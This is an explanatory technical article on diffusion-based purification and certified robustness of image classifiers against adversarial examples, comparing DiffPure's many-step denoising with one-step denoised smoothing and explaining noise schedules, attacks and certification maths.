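# Diffusion denoising as a defence against adversarial examples: one step or many

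## Adversarial examples, diffusion models and the idea of cleaning the input

Diffusion purification defends image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. The defender adds random noise to each incoming image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before the classifier labels the image. Removing the noise should also remove the attacker's alteration.

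*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. A survey of the field, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), still treats it as the canonical diffusion defence for images. DiffPure removes the noise over many calls to the diffusion model, whereas the method in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) removes it in a single call. The two methods can turn the same noisy image into noticeably different pictures, sometimes of different things.

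### Small changes that flip a label

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Changing every input value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the label. Goodfellow and his colleagues explain that a classifier adds up weighted contributions from thousands of pixel values, so an attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each tiny change to push the sum in the same direction. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a change of ε per input, the sum moves by ε·m·n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

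Researchers measure such a perturbation by its l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or by its l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Image files store colour values from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to eight of the original levels, or about 3% of the range, which people can barely see.

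An l-infinity limit cannot be converted into an equivalent l2 limit. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74. An l2 limit of 0.5, also a common choice, excludes that perturbation but allows a single value to change by 0.5, which the l-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids. The same l2 limit also allows less change per value in a larger image when the change is spread evenly. At the 224 × 224 pixels typical for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, an l2 perturbation of 0.5 changes each value by about a third of one level (1/255).

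### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the whole defence, purifier included, labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a particular attack, and it can vary widely with the attack used. In *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020), an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 95.3% of clean images correctly and none of the images attacked at 8/255. Adding a purifier lowered clean accuracy to 84.1%. Robust accuracy was then 78.9% against an attack on the classifier alone, but 54.9% against an adaptive attack, which takes the purifier into account. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the defence's accuracy against the best possible attack.

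Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a defence's worst-case accuracy. It is the share of images for which a mathematical argument guarantees the correct label, at a stated confidence, against every perturbation up to a given size. Carlini and colleagues certified their defence through randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most frequent label. On ImageNet, the defence had 82.8% clean accuracy and 71.1% certified accuracy for l2 perturbations up to 0.5. The undefended classifier, without added noise, scored 88.6% on clean images. A defence's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its lowest measured robust accuracy, provided both use the same norm and perturbation limit.

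### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the form that most purifiers use. A fixed schedule runs from timestep 0, the clean image, to timestep T, almost pure noise, and the noisy image at any timestep t is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where x is the clean image, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every pixel value, and α_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. (Ho and colleagues write it with a bar, as the running product of the factors for the individual timesteps. Carlini and colleagues write plain α_t.) Their schedule has T = 1000. At t = 100 it gives α_t ≈ 0.90, so the noisy image is 0.95 times the original plus 0.32 times noise. At t = 1000 less than 1% of the original remains.

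Dividing that mixture by √α_t restores the image to full strength and leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.34, which is the noise level, σ, for timestep 100. Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the range that attack papers use, so the same noise has σ ≈ 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. A σ reported without its scale can therefore be misread by a factor of two. On either scale, the noise at timestep 100 is more than five times as large as an 8/255 perturbation.

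Training needs nothing except clean images. The procedure picks an image, a random timestep and some noise, mixes them by the formula above, and gives the network the mixture along with the value of t. The network has to predict the noise, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, because the formula can be solved for x:

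estimated x = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · predicted noise) / √α_t

A single call to the network at any timestep therefore gives a complete estimate of the finished image. But to generate an image, Ho and colleagues start with pure noise and call the network a thousand times. After each call, the sampler moves slightly towards the current estimate, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and calls the network again at the next lower timestep.

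### The average and the single draw

Noise destroys information, so many different clean images could have produced the same noisy image. Suppose a printed letter is so noisy that it could be an O or a Q, with a 70% probability of O. The posterior mean is the average of all the possible clean images, weighted by probability, which here looks like an O with a faint tail at 30% of full ink. A posterior sample is one of those images, drawn at random with the same probabilities, so it is a sharp O 70% of the time and a sharp Q otherwise.

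The ghostly tail preserves the uncertainty for the classifier to use, but it also makes the image an unusual input for a classifier trained only on crisp letters. The crisp Q shows no sign of the uncertainty, so if the original letter was an O, the denoiser has introduced an error before the classifier runs. *NADD* (2026) describes the same situation in one dimension, with data clustered around +1 and −1. A point from the upper cluster receives noise, and the reverse path carries it to the lower one. The paper calls this purification error.

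An ideal one-step denoiser returns the posterior mean. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) derives this from the squared error used for training. For a given noisy image, the expected squared error of any guess is the variance of the possible clean images around their mean, plus the squared distance from the guess to that mean. The guess affects only the second term, which is zero when the guess is the mean. The mean tends to be blurry, especially when the noise is strong, because details that differ between plausible images average out.

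A stochastic sampler denoises an image over several steps, adding fresh noise along the way. Each step draws a plausible, slightly cleaner image given the current one, so an ideal sampler ends with a posterior sample, which is a plausible clean image given the noisy input. A deterministic sampler also calls the denoiser several times but adds no fresh noise, so it always produces the same output from the same noisy image.

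Kawar, Vaksman and Elad (2021), in *Stochastic Image Denoising by Sampling from the Posterior Distribution*, compared the two kinds of output by adding noise of σ = 0.406, on the 0-to-1 scale, and denoising the result both ways with the same network. The estimate of the mean had blurred edges. Repeated runs of their sampler gave sharp images that differed from one another, each a plausible reconstruction of the same noisy input. But in theory a posterior sample has twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean, because the true image and the sample vary independently around that mean. On photographs of faces, they measured ratios between 1.7 and 2.1.

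Real networks only approximate these ideals, and purification adds a mismatch between training and use. The network has learned to recover clean images from noisy ones, but the defender gives it a noisy image that may also contain an attack. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images move closer together as the noise increases, so adding more noise reduces the mismatch but loses more detail.

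### Why clean the input

The main alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacked images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. It works, but it requires retraining the classifier, which takes more computation than ordinary training, and Nie and colleagues point out that most such classifiers resist only the kind of attack they were trained on. A purifier avoids both problems in principle. Its generative model learns from ordinary images, separately from the classifier and from any attack, so a defender can put it in front of a classifier already in use. Attacks may still succeed, because an attacker who knows about the purifier can target the purifier and classifier together.

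Purification aims to map an attacked image back to approximately the clean one, as stated in *PurSAMERE* (2026). However, the experiments in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggest that purifiers mostly smooth out or redirect the perturbation and seldom restore the classifier's original response. Diffusion purifiers also made marked, structured changes to unattacked images, whereas simple filters and JPEG compression left them nearly unchanged. Because the defence purifies every input, attacked or not, it lowers accuracy on clean images.

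Cleaning the input is an older idea than diffusion models. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a network that assigns probabilities to images to search for a more probable image within a small l-infinity distance of the input. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced the input with the closest image that a generative adversarial network could produce. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then cut PixelDefend's claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% and evaded Defense-GAN in 45% of attempts on handwritten digits. Hill and colleagues used an energy-based model, which scores how plausible an image is, and moved the input towards better scores in about 1,500 small random steps. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) needed only a few steps and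 added random noise to the image first, which is already close to the diffusion method.

### How much noise, and how many calls to remove it

"Number of steps" can refer to two settings of a diffusion purifier. One is the starting timestep, t*, which sets how much noise the purifier adds to the image. The other is the number of denoising calls, or how many times the network runs to remove that noise.

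Adding the noise takes one step whatever the value of t*, because the forward formula jumps directly to any timestep. The confusion between the amount of noise and the number of steps comes from how the noise is removed. The standard sampler descends one timestep at a time, so t* = 100 takes a hundred calls to the model and t* = 200 takes two hundred. (Nie and colleagues let time run from 0 to 1, so a t* of 0.1 in their notation corresponds to 100 in a schedule of 1,000.)

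The number of denoising steps depends on the noise level only by default, and the defender can change it. Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon, in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020), ran a trained network on a subset of its timesteps, generating images in 100 steps instead of the full 1,000. Nichol and Dhariwal, in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), trained models with 4,000 timesteps and sampled from them in 25 to 4,000 steps without further training; 100 steps were enough for close to the best image quality. A purifier can also skip timesteps. Starting from the same noisy image at t* = 100, it can estimate the clean image in one call, use five calls by stopping at timesteps 80, 60, 40 and 20, or use a hundred by visiting every timestep.

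Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the two settings separately. In one experiment they raised t* from 30 to 300 and always used five denoising calls; in another they fixed t* and varied the number of calls, starting from one. They also used "purification steps" to mean complete rounds of adding and removing noise, and their proposed defence uses eight of these rounds. "Eight steps" in a paper may therefore mean eight calls to the network or several hundred.

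In the older energy-based purifiers, the number of steps set the strength of the cleaning. Hill and colleagues found almost no protection with 100 steps or fewer, and a gradual rise that levelled off at around 2,000. In a diffusion purifier, the strength depends instead on the amount of added noise, set by t*, which obscures both the perturbation and fine detail. The number of denoising calls and the type of sampler affect what replaces the lost detail. A comparison between one call and many is therefore informative only if both use the same t*.

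## Choosing how much noise to add

A defender has to choose the noise level, t*, before comparing one denoising call with many, and robustness depends heavily on that choice. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) lists this dependence and the number of network calls as the two main drawbacks of diffusion purification. The usual reference points are the values that Nie and colleagues chose for DiffPure.

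### How DiffPure works

DiffPure begins with the jump described above, from the input image to its noisy version at t*. Time runs continuously from 0 to 1, so α_t becomes α(t). DiffPure then solves the reverse equation of the diffusion process from t* back to zero. In practice this means many small steps of length h = 0.001, each of which replaces the current image x with

x + ½ β(t) h · [x + 2 s(x, t)] + √(β(t) h) · fresh noise

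Here β(t) is the rate at which the schedule adds noise at time t. The score, s, is the direction in which noisy images become more probable, and it equals the network's predicted noise divided by −√(1 − α(t)). The first term in the square brackets scales the image's values back up, because the forward process scaled them down. The score term moves the image towards more probable ones, and the last term adds new random noise.

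Nie and colleagues tried steps a tenth as long and found that robust accuracy barely changed. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, processing one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds at t* = 0.1 (a hundred steps), compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. The time grew in proportion to t*.

### Two theorems, and what they leave open for a single image

The first theorem in the DiffPure paper, mentioned earlier, is that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images keeps falling as the forward process adds noise to both, until the distributions match. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart.

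The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. If the length of the network's score never exceeds C_s/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖perturbation‖ + σ(t*) · C_δ + γ(t*) · C_s

where γ(t*) is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, and C_δ depends on δ and on the number of pixel values d, and is at least √(2d). (Nie and colleagues write the factor in front of C_δ as √(e^(2γ) − 1), which equals the noise level σ on the network's pixel scale.) The last two terms grow with t*, which is an argument for keeping the noise low.

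This bound is very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone is about 27, enough to move every pixel value by almost a quarter of its range. The bound also includes the full size of the perturbation at every t*, so it is tightest when the defender does not purify at all. It limits the damage purification can do but does not prove that purification removes the attack.

Neither theorem guarantees the label of any particular image. Suppose an attacker could pair each cat picture in a balanced collection with a dog picture and turn each into the other. The clean and attacked distributions would be identical, with a KL divergence of zero, but every label would be wrong. Small perturbations cannot do this, but the example shows that two distributions can match even when individual images change class. A bound on pixel distance does not guarantee the label either, since two images can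 be close in pixels and have different labels.

The noise DiffPure adds hides an adversarial perturbation in any one pixel, but the perturbation remains detectable because it forms a consistent pattern across the whole image. The distributions of noisy images produced from an original and its attacked copy are separated by the l2 length of the perturbation divided by σ, measured in standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the full 8/255 perturbation has length 1.74 and σ is 0.17 at t* = 0.1, so the separation is about ten standard deviations. Anyone who knew the original image and the pattern could tell almost without error which copy a noisy image came from. Reducing the separation to one standard deviation would take σ = 1.74, which would destroy the picture. DiffPure's protection therefore depends on the denoiser removing the pattern along with the noise,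 and on the attacker failing to find a pattern that survives.

### Converting between σ and the timestep

Work on purification usually states t*, and work on certification states σ. Carlini and colleagues give the formula that connects them:

σ² = (1 − α) / α, or equivalently α = 1 / (1 + σ²)

A σ of 0.25 gives α = 0.941, a σ of 0.5 gives α = 0.8, and a σ of 1.0 gives α = 0.5. The defender finds the timestep at which the model's schedule reaches that α, adds the noise, and multiplies the noisy image by √α before passing it to the network. Without that multiplication, the input is brighter and higher in contrast than the images the network was trained on at that timestep.

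DiffPure's schedule is linear, with β(t) rising from β_min at t = 0 to β_max at t = 1. Its CIFAR-10 model comes from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which sets the two constants to 0.1 and 20. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) works out the integral of this schedule and notes that the images run from −1 to 1. With the constants filled in,

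α(t) = exp(−(0.1 t + 9.95 t²))

At t* = 0.1 this gives α = 0.896 and the same σ of 0.34 as timestep 100 in the earlier example. At t* = 0.15 it gives α = 0.788 and σ = 0.52 on the −1-to-1 scale, or 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale. *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method that also adds noise and removes it, lists the same constants for the model families that DiffPure uses on ImageNet and on faces, so the formula covers those too. To find the time for a given σ on the −1-to-1 scale, solve for t:

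t = (−0.1 + √(0.01 + 39.8 · ln(1 + σ²))) / 19.9

The factor of two between the pixel scales matters most when reading Carlini and colleagues, who test σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Their diffusion models take pixels from −1 to 1, but they report results for pixels from 0 to 1. Their σ must also be on the 0-to-1 scale, because at σ = 0.25 they certify 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75. With 100,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing can certify a radius of at most about four times σ, so this result would be impossible if σ were half as large. On the diffusion models' scale, the noise is therefore σ = 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and the matching values of α are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

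| Setting | t* | α | σ, pixels −1 to 1 | σ, pixels 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, l2 attack | 0.075 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, l-infinity attack | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Carlini and colleagues, ImageNet, lowest noise | 0.145 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The same, middle noise | 0.259 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
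| The same, highest noise | 0.397 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

On ImageNet, DiffPure adds almost the same amount of noise as the one-step defence at its lowest setting, but removes it in 150 steps instead of one.

A value of t* does not carry over to a model with a different noise schedule. Nichol and Dhariwal's cosine schedule adds noise more slowly at the start than the linear schedule, reaching α = 0.8 about 29% of the way through instead of 14.5%. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, compared two kinds of forward process on handwritten digits. One shrinks the image as it adds noise, as DiffPure's does, and the other leaves the image at full strength. The best diffusion time was later for the second kind, and robust accuracy stayed nearly level across almost all the times they tried. They attribute this to how quickly two different images become indistinguishable under each process. But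 dividing by √α turns the first process into the second, so at equal σ the two noisy images contain the same information. At least part of the difference in the best t may come from the two processes reaching a given σ at different times, so σ, with its pixel scale, is the safer number to copy from someone else's results.

### What happened when researchers varied t*

Nie and colleagues varied t* on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and three kinds of attack. Two used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and the other with an l2 limit of 0.5. The third, StAdv, slightly shifts parts of the image without changing their colours. Clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose. Robust accuracy rose and then fell for all three attacks. According to the paper's text, it peaked at a t* of 0.075 for l-infinity, 0.1 for l2 and 0.15 for StAdv.

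The first two peaks look swapped. The main experiments use 0.1 against the l-infinity attack and 0.075 against the l2 attack. According to the same passage, the l2 attack disturbs the images least and so needs the least noise. This fits the lengths of the perturbations, which are up to 1.74 for the l-infinity attack and 0.5 for the l2 attack. Either way, both peaks lie at a σ between 0.13 and 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale.

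On CIFAR-10, with t* = 0.1 and an l-infinity limit of 8/255, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier, t* = 0.15 and a limit of 4/255, it had 67.79% clean accuracy and 40.93% robust accuracy. Both robust accuracies were higher than those of the adversarially trained classifiers with the same architectures in the paper's comparison, and AutoAttack reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to zero. These 2022 results come from 512 images per dataset, and stronger attacks by Lee and Kim later lowered the robust accuracies to 46.84% on CIFAR-10 and 38.71% on ImageNet.

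Near the peak in robust accuracy, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by only two points (91.03% to 89.02%) and raised robust accuracy by four (77.43% to 81.40%) against an attack that approximates the purifier's gradient. Drawing t* at random between 0.085 and 0.115 for each image gave 72.14% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, but with a spread of 1.45 points, so the gain over the fixed value is uncertain. A wider range, from 0.075 to 0.125, gave 69.21%.

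A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so in a separate test with a ResNet-50 classifier, Nie and colleagues used a single compromise value, t* = 0.125, against three attacks. Robust accuracy was 70.0% against l-infinity attacks with a limit of 8/255, 70.9% against l2 attacks with a limit of 1, and 55.0% against StAdv.

Lee and Kim found a higher optimum when they varied t* on CIFAR-10, using an attack that computes gradients directly through the purifier. Clean accuracy again fell as t* increased, but robust accuracy rose until about t* = 200 (0.2 in DiffPure's notation). At that point σ is 0.36 on the 0-to-1 scale, roughly twice DiffPure's noise. With a stochastic sampler, robust accuracy was 44.77% at t* = 100 and 50.43% at t* = 200. The overall pattern was similar on ImageNet.

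*DiffAttack* (2023), which tested another attack built for diffusion purifiers, also found that a moderate amount of noise worked best and that the small amounts preferred in earlier work were vulnerable. It attributes the weakness at small t* partly to gradients being easier to compute, since fewer steps make a shorter chain to differentiate. In DiffPure, a larger t* also means more denoising steps, so part of the rise in robust accuracy could come from the attack working less well, even if the extra noise removes no more of the perturbation. Lee and Kim avoided that problem by using five denoising calls at every t*, and robust accuracy still rose, so more noise does seem to help up to a point. It is less clear why their peak comes later than DiffPure's, because the two experiments differ in both the attack and the number of calls.

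### Why the best value differs between tasks

How much noise can be added without much loss of accuracy depends on what the classifier has to recognise. On high-resolution photographs of faces, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.4 and 0.5 against perturbations of 16/255. At 0.4 the noise already has σ = 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale. Raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 barely changed the clean accuracy of a classifier that detects eyeglasses (93.87% to 93.77%), but it lowered that of a classifier that detects smiles from 89.78% to 87.62%. Robust accuracy rose slightly in both cases.

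Image size and the choice of classifier matter too. The clean accuracies that Carlini and colleagues report, after one-step denoising and a vote over many noisy copies, show both effects:

| Dataset and classifier | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 83.8% | 65.8% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT pretrained on a larger dataset | 88.1% | 77.0% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, BEiT | 82.8% | 77.1% | 60.0% |

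All σ values here use the 0-to-1 scale. Accuracy falls less on the larger ImageNet pictures as the noise grows, plausibly because an object that covers more pixels gives the denoiser more evidence to average over. But the classifiers also differ, and on CIFAR-10 changing only the classifier changes accuracy by 16 points at the highest noise level.

No single value of t* suits every image, even within one dataset. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) shows cases where t* = 100 leaves too much of the attack in place, and proposes setting t* separately for each input according to its estimated distance from the distribution of clean images. This could spare clean images some unnecessary noise. It also lets an attacker target the rule that picks t*, since a perturbation that makes the input look clean would reduce the noise added. Any test of such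 a defence therefore has to include that rule.

### Finding t* for a new dataset

Lee and Kim point out that these settings cannot be properly validated in general, because diffusion models are trained without adversarial examples. Testing on clean images can show that t* is too high, but not whether it is high enough. A defender therefore has to choose an attack and a perturbation limit before choosing t*, and the resulting t* is good only for attacks of about that strength.

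1. Check the pixel scale and the schedule. Add noise at one timestep, divide by √α, subtract the original image, and confirm that the standard deviation of the remainder matches the σ from the formula.
2. Pick six to eight noise levels. For small photographs, σ from 0.05 to 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale covers all the CIFAR-10 optima above. Larger images may need a wider range.
3. Measure clean accuracy at each level, with the sampler and the number of denoising calls held fixed and several noise draws per image. Discard the levels at which clean accuracy is already unacceptable.
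4. Attack the complete defence separately at each remaining level. Perturbations made for one t* may be weak against another and would make the comparison misleading.
5. Choose t* on one set of images and report the result on another. With 512 images and a robust accuracy near 70%, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring levels mean little.

If the defender later changes the number of denoising calls, steps 3 to 5 need repeating, since the best t* may move.

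The gap between clean and robust accuracy is the most useful sign of whether the noise level is right. If clean accuracy is close to the bare classifier's but robust accuracy is far lower, there is probably too little noise. Attacked images then tend to keep the same wrong label across noise draws, and raising t* corrects many of them. With too much noise, the gap narrows because clean accuracy has fallen, and many of the images that fail under attack also fail without one. Labels change between noise draws even for clean inputs. The purified images are blurry after one denoiser call, while many calls can produce sharp images of something else once the noise has hidden the features that decide the class.

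## Denoising in one step and certifying the result

Once the noise level is set, a single call to the diffusion model is the shortest way to recover a clean-looking image. Carlini and colleagues use this approach in their defence, Diffusion Denoised Smoothing, which combines a pretrained diffusion model with a pretrained classifier without changing either. They preferred one call partly because they expected further calls to lose information about the original image, and partly because one call takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times. This repetition makes it possible to prove that no small perturbation can change the label.

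### The algorithm, followed through one pixel

For example, the noise level might be σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1 (0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale), and a pixel's clean value might be 0.4.

1. Find t*. The noise level gives α = 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, which the linear schedule reaches at about timestep 145 of 1,000. For a schedule without an exact formula for t*, a simple search works, because α only falls as t grows.
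2. Add noise and rescale. Suppose the random draw for this pixel is −1.2. The noisy value is 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.2, and multiplying by √0.8 = 0.894 gives x_t = −0.179.
3. Call the model once. The network receives the whole noisy image and the timestep, and predicts the noise in every pixel value. Suppose it predicts −1.0 for this one.
4. Recover the clean value. The formula (x_t − √(1 − α) · predicted noise) / √α gives (−0.179 + 0.447) / 0.894 = 0.30.
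5. Classify. On the 0-to-1 scale the estimate is 0.65, where the clean pixel was 0.70. The classifier labels the image made up of all these estimates.

The estimate in step 4 differs from the clean value by 0.1, which is σ times the error in the predicted noise (0.5 × 0.2). The same relation holds for every pixel, so if σ doubles, the same error in the predicted noise produces twice the error in the estimate.

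### From many noisy copies to a guarantee

An unlucky noise sample can still produce a wrong label. Randomized smoothing repeats the five steps with fresh noise each time and returns the most frequent label. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier. Its vote shares cannot change abruptly, because a small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most frequent label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, state the guarantee, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019. The smoothed classifier returns the same label for every perturbation whose l2 length is below

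R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1.

The formula follows from the separation between noisy distributions described in the previous section. A perturbation of length r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. This helps the attacker most when the boundaries between labels are flat and at right angles to the movement. The top label's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. No other boundaries allow a larger change in either share. The two shares are equal when r = R.

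With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If 99% of noisy copies receive the top label and 1% the runner-up, it grows to 1.16. Doubling σ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but more noise also makes the labels less consistent. (R has the same pixel scale as σ.)

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by counting votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The defender uses a small batch of noisy copies to identify the likely top label, then a much larger, fresh batch to compute a lower confidence bound on pA. The calculation assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival label, which gives a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound on pA).

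The certified radius depends heavily on the size of the larger batch. Suppose again that σ = 0.5 and that 90% of the copies agree. At 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is 0.38 with 100 copies and 0.61 with 10,000, close to the ideal 0.64. Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about pA, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000.

### What the certificate covers

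The guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks by someone who knows the denoiser, the classifier and the noise level. Gradient masking cannot inflate it because the calculation involves no attack. It also avoids the main uncertainty about DiffPure, which is whether the denoiser removes the adversarial pattern. Salman and colleagues point out that their denoisers only need to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. If the pipeline labels noisy copies of an image consistently, the theorem rules out a successful attack within the radius.

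The certificate applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier or any single denoised image. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so researchers need a test set's true labels to count the images that are both certified and correctly classified. In use, the defender certifies the image that arrives, which may already contain an attack. If the perturbation is shorter than the certified radius around that image, the clean original would have received the same label.

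A defender who only wants a label can use fewer copies. The prediction routine that Carlini and colleagues use runs a binomial test to check whether the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain, and abstains if it is not.

The certified radius is an l2 length, which makes the certificate weak against l-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an l2 length of up to 1.74. At σ = 0.17, the noise level DiffPure uses against that attack, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.65. More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports a re-run of the one-step defence on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, which certified 7.3% of images at a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover every 8/255 perturbation. On ImageNet, a perturbation of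 4/255 can have an l2 length of 6.1, which is beyond every radius reported below.

The usual confidence level is 99.9%, so each image has up to a 0.1% risk that its certificate is false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops classifiers with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this risk is too high for security-critical uses that need an absolute guarantee. Reducing the risk requires more noisy copies of each image.

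Certification is already slow, mainly because it requires classifying many noisy copies of each image. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per ImageNet image and 100,000 per CIFAR-10 image, and each copy needs one pass through the denoiser and one through the classifier. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card they processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second, or about two minutes per certified image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports 3 minutes 52 seconds for one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies on a similar card. With DiffPure's 150 denoising steps, certifying an ImageNet image with the same number of copies would take 1.5 million denoiser calls.

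Lin and colleagues avoid most of these passes by approximating how input noise spreads through the classifier, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But they draw their votes from the approximate distribution, so the confidence bound describes the approximation, and the guarantee for the real classifier depends on how accurate that approximation is.

### What the one-step defence certified

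On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT-large, a classifier with 305 million parameters. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen images. The certified accuracies, with σ and the radius on the 0-to-1 scale, were:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
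| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because there is a limit on the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, that limit is 0.80, however well the denoiser works. Researchers usually quote the best figure in each column, but no single setting achieves them all. For example, the setting that gives 71.1% at radius 0.5 gives 0% at radius 1.0.

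The best earlier certified defence in their comparison reached 57% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues' original denoised smoothing, which put custom denoisers in front of a pretrained ResNet-50, reached 33%. Without a denoiser, the same ResNet-50 had only 4%, because ordinary classifiers perform poorly on images with Gaussian noise. Kyungmin Lee's earlier attempt with a diffusion-type model, in 2021, reached 41%.

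The rise from 33% to 71.1% came from a better classifier as well as from diffusion models. When Lei and colleagues re-ran the one-step defence with a smaller classifier, it certified 61.0% at radius 0.5. The comparison is somewhat fairer on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% at radius 0.5 with a Wide-ResNet trained only on that dataset, against 41% for Salman and colleagues with a ResNet-110.

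The advantage disappears at larger radii. The best earlier method, which trains its classifiers for smoothing from the start, certified 23.4% of ImageNet images at radius 3, compared with 13.1% for the one-step defence. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds features of the wrong class when an image is extremely noisy.

The number of copies may also contribute. Certifying radius 3 at σ = 1.0 allows no more than three of the 10,000 copies to receive a different label. According to *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the earlier methods used 100,000 copies, of which about 100 could differ, so they could tolerate about three times the error rate.

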